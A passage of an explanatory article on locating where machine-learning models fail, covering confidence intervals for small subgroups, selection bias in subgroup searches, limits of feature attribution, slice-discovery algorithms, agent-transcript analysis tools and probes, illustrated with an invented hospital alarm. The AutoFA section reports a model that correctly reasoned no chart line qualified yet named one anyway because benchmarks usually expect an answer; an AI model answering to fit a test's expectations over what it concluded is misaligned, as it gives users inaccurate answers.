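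Even this formula gives intervals that are too narrow for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails at the extremes, giving a margin of error of zero if the alarm is right about all 10 patients in a group. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that is more reliable with few cases. The Wilson interval is 72% to 100% for 10 right out of 10, and about 50% to 78% for 26 right out of 40.

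Medical evaluations often have this problem, even when they cover many people. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women, but few of them had cancer, and 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. In one subgroup, defined by the make of X-ray machine, the cancer detection rate was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI than with people alone. That is a difference of two women out of 35 cases, and the interval ran from −14.3 points to 0. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, which studied a model of patient deterioration, had more than 60,000 samples. The smallest subgroup it identified had over 300 patients, enough to distinguish its results from noise.

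Most developers of radiology software have not published the figures an operator would need. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 products and found that only 77 gave both the number of patients and the product's performance by sex, age or ethnicity. Of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis detectors, 14 may have been too small to compare men with women.

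Without those figures, an operator can only work out how bad a group's result could be. If a group makes up a share $x$ of the cases and overall accuracy is $S$, the worst case is that every error falls inside the group:

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1-S}{x}$$

Walston and colleagues apply this to *sensitivity*, the share of diseased patients that a product detects. One chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients, so its sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66%. For a group as small as the dialysis patients, 4% of the total, the same calculation gives a negative number, so an alarm that is right 92% of the time overall could be wrong about every one of them.

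### Why a hypothesis needs fresh cases

Search tools look for errors, so the slices they return are full of errors. Suppose a tool groups the alarm's 800 errors by similarity and returns a slice of 30 patients, all over 80 and admitted at night. The alarm's accuracy on this slice is 0%. But the records contain 375 patients over 80 who were admitted at night, and the alarm was right about the other 345. Its accuracy on the whole group is 92%, the same as for everyone, so the description doesn't identify a failure even though it fits every patient in the slice.

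Counting the whole group removes that mistake, but not the effect of picking the worst group out of many. If the alarm's true accuracy is 92% in each of 100 separate groups of 40 patients, about one group will have 8 or more errors by chance. The measured accuracy in that group will be 80% or lower, at least 12 points below the true value. On the next 40 patients from the group, the expected accuracy is still 92%.

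The reason is that a measured gap $\hat g$ is the true gap $g$ plus an accidental error $e$:

$$\hat g = g + e$$

The error $e$ averages zero over all groups, but it averages more than zero among the groups that a developer selects *because* $\hat g$ is large, since a chance error that raises $\hat g$ makes a group more likely to be selected. Measuring the gap on new cases gives a new error $e'$, which averages zero even for the selected groups because it had no influence on the selection. A developer should therefore settle on a group's description first, then measure the gap on fresh cases that match it, chosen without regard to whether the model got them right.

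Repantis and colleagues show how much can disappear at this step. On one benchmark for language models, 20 of their 34 candidate properties showed a difference in error rate of at least 10 points in the first half of the data. Only one stood out from chance, with an error rate 36 points *lower* than the rest. In the second half, that difference was 5 points. They note that selection may have exaggerated the effect, but that this result doesn't prove the true difference is zero.

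Small groups are the most likely to mislead because their results vary most, and a ranking puts the most extreme results first. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun et al., 2025) searched for the groups on which a classifier ranked cases worst, allowing any group of at least 20. On each of five datasets, the top five groups averaged between 22 and 29 members, and only one of those 25 groups passed a significance test on separate data. When the search favoured larger, more balanced groups and filtered the results for significance, the top groups on the four larger datasets had hundreds or thousands of members. On the smallest dataset, which had fewer than 2,500 cases to search, the filter discarded almost every group.

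Fresh cases also reduce the correction needed for testing many candidates. If the developer searches all 9,920 regions in one half of the records and tests only the best 10 in the other half, the second half needs a correction for only 10 tests. If the group of 40 patients in the table above is among those 10 and has 40 fresh cases, the chance of catching its failure at this stage is 41% instead of 2%. But each half of the records contains only half the patients. With 200 dialysis patients instead of 400, the margin of error grows from under 5 points to almost 7.

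A person's guess about where a model fails needs to be tested on fresh cases, just as an algorithm's does. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked people to describe in words where an image model failed, then tested each description on up to 40 matching images. A developer who rewords a description after seeing its results needs new cases to test the revised version, because the old ones helped shape it.

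### What feature attributions leave open

Searching for failure regions requires records of what happened to each patient, whereas feature attribution needs only the model and its inputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on using feature attribution to look for faults.

The theorems cover attribution methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output over a set of reference cases. The dialysis patient's attribution in the first section, with +0.31 for creatinine, was complete. A method is *linear* if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural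 networks. The theorems also require a moderately rich class of models, in which a model can behave one way near a given patient and another way further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Two imaginary alarms illustrate the argument. Each adds up one curve per measurement, so its SHAP value for creatinine is the height of the creatinine curve at the patient's level minus that curve's average height over the reference patients. In alarm A, the curve rises steadily and is 0.31 above its average at this patient's level. In alarm B, the curve peaks at a lower creatinine level, 0.40 above its average, and has fallen to 0.31 above it by this patient's level. Both alarms therefore give creatinine a SHAP value of +0.31.

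Now a doctor asks whether the score would fall if this patient's creatinine were slightly lower. For alarm A it would, and for alarm B it would rise. The doctor sees +0.31 either way, so any rule for reading the number gives the same answer for both alarms and is wrong about one of them. Call the rule's chance of answering "yes" when the score would fall its sensitivity, and its chance of answering "no" when the score would not fall its specificity. In the worst case,

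$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 50% on each, which is exactly this limit. A cleverer rule cannot help, because the attribution doesn't contain the answer.

This result describes the worst case, and most real alarms may be less troublesome than alarm B. But alarm B is a fairly ordinary model. It adds up one curve per measurement, and one of those curves has a peak.

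*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows when a model for tabular data is simple enough to avoid this problem. In the paper, an explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the output alone leaves possible. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because a deep enough tree can give any finite set of other patients any scores without changing this patient's SHAP values. Seeing the explanations for many patients does not remove the problem, but limiting the trees' depth makes SHAP informative. The November 2026 version extends the negative result to additive models whose curves are unlimited trees, so an additive form is not enough by itself.

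The person reading the explanation must also know that the model is simple. A doctor can rule out alarm B by seeing the whole creatinine curve, or by knowing that the developer forced it never to fall, as Salvadé and Hillel's method allows. This is an advantage of glass-box models over an attribution that reports one number per feature.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that when a group of features is correlated, attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions, but attributions to groups of features can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a computer-checked proof that a ranking of correlated features can't be both faithful to each model and stable under retraining. For example, creatinine and urea, another waste product, tend to rise together, so two equally accurate alarms might rely on different ones. If retraining replaces one alarm with the other, a faithful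 ranking has to change. Averaging over many retrained models gives a stable result but leaves some features tied. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) instead traces the problem to the requirement of linearity, which lets very different functions share the same SHAP-style values, and proposes dropping it.

Bilodeau and colleagues themselves give the more practical reply, recommending testing the model directly. A developer can find out how a slightly lower creatinine would change the score by changing that input and running the alarm again. Testing how the alarm behaves across a range of similar patients takes many more runs. A computer can do these unsupervised, but a nurse at the bedside would need somebody to build the tool.

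Günther and colleagues still consider attributions a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code. They also count a model as ruled out only when the explanation excludes it with certainty, and leave open what a person could infer with high probability. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an imperfect explanation can still help doctors predict what a model will do and decide when to follow it. Experiments on doctors can test that claim. The theorems do not contradict it, but they do mean that an attribution cannot prove how the alarm treats other patients. No explanation of the alarm can replace the records of who deteriorated, because without them nobody knows which outputs were wrong.

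### What a correct diagnosis is worth

Suppose the dialysis patients pass every check, and the hospital sends all 400 to clinicians who are right about 80% of them. The clinicians get 320 right where the alarm got 260, a gain of 60. Now suppose that the hospital picked the wrong group, and the alarm is really right about 93% of the 400 patients it sends. The clinicians still get 320 right, but the alarm would have got 372, so the hospital loses 52 correct decisions. In general, for $n$ cases on which people are right with frequency $h$ and the model with frequency $m$,

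$$\text{gain} = n\,(h - m)$$

This formula does not include the model's overall accuracy. The model can do much worse than average in a region that is still not worth routing to people, because people do even worse there.

The formula also shows how sure the hospital has to be of the diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right with probability $p$, the expected gain is $60p - 52(1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ is above 46%. If 10% of flagged regions are false, routing the patients in a flagged region of this size to clinicians gains about 49 correct decisions on average. But suppose 20 of the 9,920 candidate regions are weak, and an uncorrected search flags all 20 along with about 495 false ones. Each flagged region then has only a 4% chance of being weak, and routing its patients to clinicians loses about 48 correct decisions on average.

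A rough measurement is sometimes enough. If the hospital had named dialysis patients in advance, checked only 40 of them and found the model right on 26, the Wilson interval for its accuracy would run from 50% to 78%. The whole interval is below the clinicians' 80%, so routing these patients to clinicians is probably the better choice. If the clinicians were right only 70% of the time, the same 40 cases would not be enough to decide.

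The hospital must measure $h$ as carefully as $m$, on the same kind of patient and under normal working conditions. Clinicians who are right about 80% of all patients may do worse on dialysis patients, whose warning signs are harder to read. The 400 extra assessments also take time away from other work. If the clinicians' accuracy on these patients is 65%, the gain of 60 disappears. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. A hospital that considers a missed deterioration ten times as bad as a false alarm should weight the errors accordingly before comparing the clinicians with the alarm, which may change the result.

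## Tests on known failures: algorithms that search for failure regions

Before the hospital can compare clinicians with the alarm on dialysis patients, somebody has to propose that group as worth checking. An algorithm can propose such groups, but nobody has a full list of a real model's weak regions, so nobody can tell which ones the algorithm missed. Researchers therefore test these algorithms on known failures. They plant a failure in a model, or have experts label one, then count how often the algorithm finds it without being given the answer.

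### Planting a failure

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built 1,235 tests of this kind in *Domino*. One example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so the model can learn to detect the drain instead. It then misses collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, which could be fatal. Hospital records may not include whether an X-ray shows a drain, in which case searching them would not find these patients.

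Each test consists of a dataset and a model that is at least 10 percentage points less accurate on one known group than on other cases. Eyuboglu and colleagues planted the failures in three ways, which match the three possible causes of the invented alarm's failures on dialysis patients.

| Planted failure | How the researchers made it | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Rare group | The group makes up 1% to 10% of its class | The training data include too few dialysis patients |
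| Misleading correlation | The right answer tends to occur together with some other feature | The model treats high creatinine as sudden kidney failure |
| Wrong labels | 1% to 30% of the group's labels are false | The records log routine transfers as deteriorations |

The algorithm proposes groups from one part of the data, then ranks the cases in another part by how strongly they belong to each group. The usual score is *precision at 10*, the share of the ten top-ranked cases that belong to the planted group, using the ranking for the proposed group that matches it best.

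A trained model may also have weaknesses that nobody planted. If an algorithm correctly found one of these, the test would count it as a miss. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added simulated models whose other errors were random, so that the planted failure was probably the only one to find.

### Tables: trying combinations of conditions

Hospital records and loan applications have named columns, so an algorithm can try combinations of conditions directly. The difficulty is the number of combinations. Just 20 yes-or-no features produce 9,920 groups defined by up to three conditions, and far more if the algorithm allows more conditions.

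Slice Finder, the tool in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, can search in two ways. The first trains a decision tree to separate the cases that the model gets wrong. A tree puts each patient in exactly one branch, so this method cannot return overlapping groups such as dialysis patients and patients over 65. The second starts with single conditions and then tries combinations of them, which allows overlaps.

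*AutoSlicer* (2022) first tests each group defined by one condition, then takes the groups with the smallest p-values and adds one more condition to each. It skips any combination that lies inside a group it has already flagged or found too small. For example, if it has flagged dialysis patients, it does not test dialysis patients admitted at night.

SliceLine, which Sagadeeva and Boehm introduced in 2021, gives each group $S$ a score that weighs its error rate against its size:

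$$\text{score}(S) = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

Here $\bar e_S$ is the error rate in the group, $\bar e$ is the error rate overall, $n$ is the number of cases and $|S|$ is the number in the group. The developer chooses the weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1. The full dataset always scores zero. With some invented counts for the alarm, the scores look like this:

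| Group | Patients | Errors | Error rate | Score, α = 0.95 | Score, α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| Over 65 | 4,000 | 360 | 9% | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Admitted at night | 3,000 | 255 | 8.5% | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| On dialysis | 400 | 140 | 35% | 2.01 | 3.10 |
| On dialysis, over 65 | 200 | 84 | 42% | 1.59 | 3.72 |
| On dialysis, admitted at night | 100 | 45 | 45% | −0.56 | 3.59 |

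Dialysis patients rank first when α is 0.95. Raising α to 0.99 gives group size less weight, and dialysis patients over 65 rank first instead. The model does fail on both groups, so the choice of α partly determines which one the hospital investigates.

The score also lets SliceLine rule out groups without examining them. Adding a condition can remove patients and errors but never add any, so no subgroup of the 100 dialysis patients admitted at night can contain more than 45 errors. Suppose the developer ignores groups of fewer than 50 patients. The best possible subgroup then has 45 errors among 50 patients, and with α at 0.95 it would score −0.21, well below the 2.01 for all dialysis patients. SliceLine can therefore discard all these subgroups and is still guaranteed to find the highest-scoring group. That group may still score highly by chance, so it needs checking on fresh cases like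 any other group.

These methods can only find groups that the columns describe. If no column recorded dialysis, the search might return "high creatinine" instead, or nothing useful.

### Images and text: clustering similar cases

Photographs and free text have no such columns. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced along with their tests, first turns each input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar inputs get similar numbers. For images, Domino uses a network trained on images and their captions, which places images and phrases in the same embedding space.

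Domino then sorts the embeddings into clusters with a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups. It looks for the clusters that make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(z_i \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)\,\big[\,p_j(y_i)\,q_j(\hat y_i)\,\big]^{\gamma}$$

For image $i$, $z_i$ is the embedding, $y_i$ the right answer and $\hat y_i$ the model's prediction. Each cluster $j$ has a share $\pi_j$ of the data. The term $\mathcal{N}$ favours clusters of similar images, and the bracket, weighted by the exponent $\gamma$, favours clusters whose members have the same right answer and the same prediction. X-rays of collapsed lungs that the model missed therefore tend to form their own cluster, whereas without the bracket they might be grouped with those it recognised. Domino then searches a list of phrases for the one whose embedding best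 matches what is distinctive about each cluster.

Domino identified 36% of the planted groups across the 1,235 tests, which covered photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. No earlier method had identified more than 23%. Because Domino still missed nearly two thirds of the planted groups, a developer who runs it and finds nothing has learned little about whether the model has weak regions.

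A model can also fail on similar-looking images for different reasons. In *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), Wang, Adebayo and colleagues instead group cases by which training examples affected the model's error on them. An *influence function* estimates how much the error on one case would change if a particular training example counted slightly more. Their method summarises these influences as a list of numbers for each case, then clusters the lists. It outperformed earlier methods on two benchmarks.

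One cluster of the alarm's errors might trace back to training records that label a routine transfer to the dialysis unit as a deterioration. A developer could then find and correct those records. Clusters of similar patients would not lead the developer to them. But the method requires the training data and the model's internal numbers, so a hospital that bought the alarm from a manufacturer could not apply it.

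### Testing guesses written in words

Some newer methods first describe images in words, so that the images can be searched in the same way as a table. HiBug2 (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) has a vision-language model tag each image or object, then looks for combinations of tags that are associated with errors.

Tags work less well when the failure depends on how things relate. An object detector may mistake a dumpster for a truck because the two look alike, or miss a bicycle because a person is standing in front of it. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write full descriptions of possible failures. Some come from the model's general knowledge of the task, such as that bicycles are hard to detect at night, and others from captions of the images. A vision-language model then rates how well each object fits each description. The method keeps a description if errors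 become more frequent as the fit improves. It kept the description of dumpsters that look like trucks, but rejected the one of very distant cars because their errors showed no consistent trend.

The trend test measures the slope over many short stretches of the ranked objects and keeps the steepest, so chance alone will produce some steep slopes. A version using a standard rank correlation did about as well, and its results remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

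To create known failures, Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran five vision models on about 12,000 images and collected their errors. Three senior researchers defined 42 kinds of failure, half of them for object detection, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the definitions. The detection results were:

| Share of top-ranked cases in the labelled failure | HiBug (2023), adapted | HiBug2 | GH-ESD |
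|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Top 10 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Top 20 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

GH-ESD improves on HiBug2, the strongest earlier method, by 10 percentage points for the top ten cases. For the top five, the improvement nearly disappears when HiBug2 uses the same language model as GH-ESD.

The number of results matters as much, because people have to read them. HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations of tags, and GH-ESD returned 102 descriptions. A language model judged 74% of the descriptions relevant to a labelled failure, compared with 36% of the combinations. The descriptions also covered more of the labelled failures, 90% compared with 71%. However, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also generated the descriptions and may have scored its own wording more highly.

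Most of GH-ESD's success came from the language model's general knowledge. Descriptions that the model wrote from a short account of the task had a precision at 10 of 0.62, while descriptions drawn from the images had 0.21. Together they reached 0.73. A language model's training text includes a lot about bicycles and trucks, but probably nothing about how one hospital records its dialysis transfers. In a specialised setting, the people who do the work may need to supply the descriptions.

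### Separating two causes of failure

Concept bottleneck models let a developer look for the cause of a group of failures as well as the group itself, because the developer can check whether an error arose in predicting the concepts or in computing the answer from them. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) built a search method on this idea in *CB-SLICE*.

The method takes the cases that the model got wrong and finds the concepts that most affect the answer. For concept $i$, which the model considers present with probability $\hat c_i$, it computes

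$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y) + \hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's original prediction, $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ and $\hat y_{c_i=1}$ are its predictions with the concept switched off and on, and $D$ measures how far two predictions differ. The method then clusters the errors by the model's confidence that the most influential concepts were present, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most strongly determine which cases belong to it.

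In some clusters, the model predicted the concepts wrongly. In one test, a model had to add two handwritten digits, and CB-SLICE found a group of errors in which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2. Nobody had planted this failure. Konforti and colleagues suggest collecting more examples that help the model tell the two digits apart.

In other clusters, the model predicted every listed concept correctly and still gave the wrong answer, usually because the combination of concepts was rare in training. A model that classified faces as male or female made errors on blond men without big noses. Only about 1.5% of the men had this combination, compared with about 22% of the women. The developer needs more training examples of such men, and better recognition of hair or noses would not help.

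The method can also show that a seemingly obvious explanation is incomplete. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, models tend to misclassify land birds photographed against water, and researchers usually blame the background. But the model that Konforti and colleagues examined got about 80% of these birds right, and they traced one group of its errors to the concept "medium size". About 94% of the birds with that label were waterbirds, so the model was likely to misclassify a land bird that it wrongly considered medium-sized. The errors occur among land birds photographed against water, but the background is only part of the reason.

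Konforti and colleagues also measured how much of each whole cluster belonged to the known failure. For concept bottleneck models whose two steps they trained together, the results were:

| Dataset | Domino: top ten / whole cluster | HiBug2: top ten / whole cluster | CB-SLICE: top ten / whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
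| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum (digits) | 0.41 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

Precision at 10 can make a method look better than it is. On Waterbirds, 62% of Domino's ten top-ranked images belonged to the known failure, but only 24% of its whole cluster did. CB-SLICE has an advantage in this comparison because it clusters only errors, and errors are concentrated in the known failures. A developer would still have to turn CB-SLICE's clusters into descriptions and measure the model's accuracy on all the cases that fit each description.

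Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same dataset. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a perfect score of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues measured between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the model. The choice of data may explain part of the difference. Background and bird type are not linked in the benchmark's official validation set. Konforti and colleagues replaced that set with images from the training data, where land birds on water are rare. This makes the search harder and closer to the one a developer faces before anyone knows about the problem.

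CB-SLICE depends on a complete and accurate set of concepts. If nobody included dialysis, it cannot name dialysis as the cause. It also requires a concept bottleneck model. If the deployed alarm is another kind of network, a developer can train a concept bottleneck model on the same records and study that, but the two models may fail for different reasons.

### Asking a person during the search

The methods described so far search without human help and present their results at the end. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) instead has a person answer questions during the search. In its example, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because it associates cold places with the north. An algorithm could look for a similar error, such as GPT-5's wrong answer that Paris is south of Ulaanbaatar, and a person could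 judge whether the two mistakes belong together.

After each reply, a small classifier updates its estimate of which other cases belong to the group. The algorithm then selects another case to be labelled. The most effective strategies selected the cases about which the classifier was least certain. Zhang, Wald and colleagues tested this on online comments from a dataset for detecting toxic language, using internal activations from the language model Llama 3.1. For a group of comments labelled "disagree", a small neural network, which needed careful adjustment, reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labelled comments out of 12,504 (2%). A simpler classifier, using features from a sparse autoencoder, reached 83.0% with 1,000 labelled comments.

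Groups with a distinctive vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. For the "disagree" and "sad" groups, some versions barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. A nurse could plausibly answer a few dozen questions like "is this the same kind of mistake?", but not a thousand.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without the group's share of the test data, which Zhang, Wald and colleagues do not give. The figures measure how often the classifier correctly decides whether a comment belongs to the group. If only 15% of comments belonged to it, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time. They also do not show that a toxicity detector does worse on these groups, so the experiment tests whether a few answers are enough to outline a group that people had already defined, which is easier than discovering a failure.

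### Reading the transcripts of agents

Language-model agents carry out tasks over many steps and leave a transcript of their reasoning and actions. Developers can read the transcript to find where a task went wrong, and they increasingly use other language models to do this.

One approach is to check each transcript against a fixed list of faults. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) applied a list of 45 faults to agents doing research tasks and recorded 12,712 instances in 800 analyses. The most common fault, "uncorrected self-awareness", appeared in 82.5% of the analyses. A fault that common may be important, but the label does little to distinguish one failed task from another.

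AutoFA, an open-source tool that NVIDIA released in November 2026, first assigns each failure to a cause on a fixed list of known causes, according to PyTorchKR's *AutoFA* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean. A coding agent then reads the transcripts for patterns that aren't on the list and writes a short program to detect each one. Developers can run the same programs on the next version of the model to see whether a failure has become less common.

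In one of NVIDIA's examples, a model was asked which line on a chart always stays above the others. It correctly worked out that no line does, but then reasoned that benchmark questions usually have a line as the answer, and named the yellow one in all three attempts. Giving the kind of answer a test would normally require accounted for 21% of the model's failures on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and 26% on BabyVision, another visual benchmark. NVIDIA suspects the cause is that the training data rarely included "none" or "unknown" as a correct answer.

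Some apparent failures were faults in the test. According to Barlark's *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026), 11% of CharXiv failures had a wrong reference answer. The post, from a blog written by a language model, summarizes NVIDIA's announcement. Across four visual benchmarks, 8% of failures came from defects in the task or the grading. In a sample analysis of coding problems, PyTorchKR counted 62 failures that the tool attributed to the grader rejecting a correct answer. All 62 came from ten problems, so correcting a few entries would remove them.

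The invented hospital would face the same problem if its records listed routine transfers as deteriorations. A developer who retrained the alarm on those records would teach it the mistake. People who look closely can often tell whether the fault lies with the model or with the data or task used to judge it. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators judged whether the agent or the task caused each of 158 coding-agent failures, and their agreement was above 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

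The evidence for AutoFA comes from NVIDIA, which chose both the data and the judge. On 4,110 failures of one of NVIDIA's own models, AutoFA found 31 failure patterns that met the company's quality criteria, while an agent that wrote its detectors in a single pass found one. Barlark adds that AutoFA's descriptions matched the model's behaviour in 78% to 90% of reviewed cases, against 60% to 69% for the simpler agent. When NVIDIA pooled all four benchmarks, however, the rate was 75% for both. These checks measure whether a reported pattern is real. They can't show how many failures AutoFA missed, because nobody planted the failures.

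Other tools look for the exact step where a task went wrong. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* introduces AgentRx, which was 23.6% more successful at locating that step than a prompted language model. *SAFARI* is designed for transcripts too long for a model to read at once. When the fault lay far beyond that limit, its precision was 0.58, so about four in ten of the faults it identified were wrong.

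Scale Labs tested its diagnostic reports by measuring how much they helped experts improve a spreadsheet agent. Experts who used the reports raised the agent's success rate by 30.4 percentage points, from 27.0% to 57.4%. Those who used an analysis by Claude Code, a general coding agent, raised it by 16.2 points. This test is more useful than counting correct labels, but Scale Labs was evaluating its own product.

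A hospital or bank would also have to consider privacy, because AutoFA sends parts of the transcripts to the user's chosen model provider, and the transcripts might contain patient or customer records.

### Predicting an error in a single case

An operator with one output on the screen may want a warning about that output rather than a list of weak regions. A probe can provide one. Researchers run the model on cases with known answers, record its activations $a$ at some layer, and mark each output as right or wrong. They then fit a set of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

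$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

is high for the wrong outputs and low for the right ones. For a new case, the probe needs only the activations, so it can give a warning before anyone knows the outcome, and sometimes before the model has written its answer. Researchers usually measure a probe by its *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output.

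Probes are less reliable on unfamiliar data. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes on a language model's activations, recorded after the model had read a trivia question but before it began to answer. The probes also predicted errors on other factual questions better than the model's stated confidence did, but they did much worse on mathematics. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025) found that probes trained on one dataset often failed on others. A hospital should therefore test a probe on data from its own patients before relying on it, even if the probe did well elsewhere.

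A high AUROC can also come from recognising difficult groups instead of individual errors. Suppose a probe on the invented alarm detects only whether a patient is on dialysis. Dialysis patients account for 17.5% of the errors (140 of 800) but only 2.8% of the correct outputs (260 of 9,200), so the probe's AUROC is

$$0.5 + \frac{0.175 - 0.028}{2} \approx 0.57$$

It beats guessing, yet it gives every dialysis patient the same score and cannot tell the nurse which of their alarms are false.

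Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found a similar result for predictors that read the partial transcripts of coding agents. These predictors had an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how other models had done on the same software issue reached 0.92. Developers would not have that score for a new issue, so it cannot replace the predictors, but it shows how much the difficulty of the issue matters. After Assunção accounted for this difficulty and the ability of the model, the transcripts added nothing measurable.

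The distinction affects what a developer should do next. In a small trial with repeated runs, the same model often solved an issue on one attempt and failed on another. Trying again can correct an unlucky run, but it won't help with an issue the model cannot solve. The predictors could not distinguish these cases. Assunção studied transcripts, not activations, but researchers can check a probe similarly by measuring its AUROC within a single group. If the AUROC among dialysis patients alone is close to 0.5, the hospital has found a failure region but still cannot identify the false alarms within it.

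### Unknown failures, missing outcomes and the reader

A benchmark of known failures cannot measure how well a method finds unknown ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside their labelled failures with the correct answer, which made the scoring clean but removed any unexpected failures a method might have found. CB-SLICE found an unexpected failure, the misread 3, and Konforti and colleagues could assess it only by examining the examples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a search is limited by the available data and that automatically generated guesses may be incomplete, and they recommend closer cooperation between algorithms and people.

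Benchmarks also come with the right answers, which are often missing once a model is in use. A fraud analyst who freezes an account may never learn whether the customer was honest. In the hospital, acting on an alarm can change the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. If a nurse responds in time to prevent a deterioration, the alarm looks false in the records. A search of those records could then flag as failures the patients for whom the alarm is most useful. Probes don't need an outcome for each new case, but training them requires correct outcomes.

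Finally, most of these scores involve no person reading the results. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* warns that even a handful of weak groups can overwhelm a user who has to investigate each one. For this reason, CB-SLICE ranks its clusters, putting first those whose members are similar and share the same wrong prediction. Even a good cluster needs interpreting. Researchers running a benchmark already know that the ten X-rays in a cluster have no chest drain, but a developer has to work out what they have in common, which is why Johnson and colleagues tested Domino's output on people. The suggested descriptions are not always reliable either, since Domino produced the exact name of the planted group in only 35% of its tests.

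## Experiments on whether people can diagnose a model

Somebody has to describe a slice of cases in words before a hospital can act on it. For example, a hospital can stop using its alarm for "patients on dialysis" but not for "cluster 7". Researchers have tested whether people can do this by asking them to make a claim about a model, such as where it fails or what it relies on, and checking whether the claim is true. This skill is separate from handling a single case well.

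### Describing a failure from examples

Johnson and colleagues trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs, without planting any faults in it. They made 60 slices from photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino produced 20, and PlaneSpot, another algorithm that clusters similar errors, produced 20 more. The remaining 20 were random samples of photographs in which the model had missed the object.

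The participants were 15 computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, the student looked at 20 photographs with the model's errors outlined in red, described a group on which the model does badly, and then marked the photographs that fitted the description. Three students described each slice, and the study collected 180 of these hypotheses in total.

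To check a hypothesis, the researchers searched for photographs that matched the description, whether or not the model had detected the object in them. They required at least 15 such photographs and found enough for 136 of the 180 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 points below its overall accuracy on that object.

| What the students saw | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
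|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot slices | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino slices | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly beat random errors, but the results for PlaneSpot were too uncertain to separate it from either.

A developer who acted on the Domino descriptions would still be wrong about one time in four and would have no easy way to tell when. How well a description fitted its slice did not predict whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Because the algorithms select errors, a description can fit a slice well without identifying a real failure.

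The students also disagreed about how to describe the slices. All three readers gave the same description for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. Two developers who read the same slice might therefore collect different data to fix it.

The sample was small, and the fifteen students were neither professional developers nor specialists. Their lack of expertise matters less for pictures of giraffes than it would for X-rays, where a radiologist might immediately see what ten images have in common and a student might not.

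### Judging a model from heatmaps

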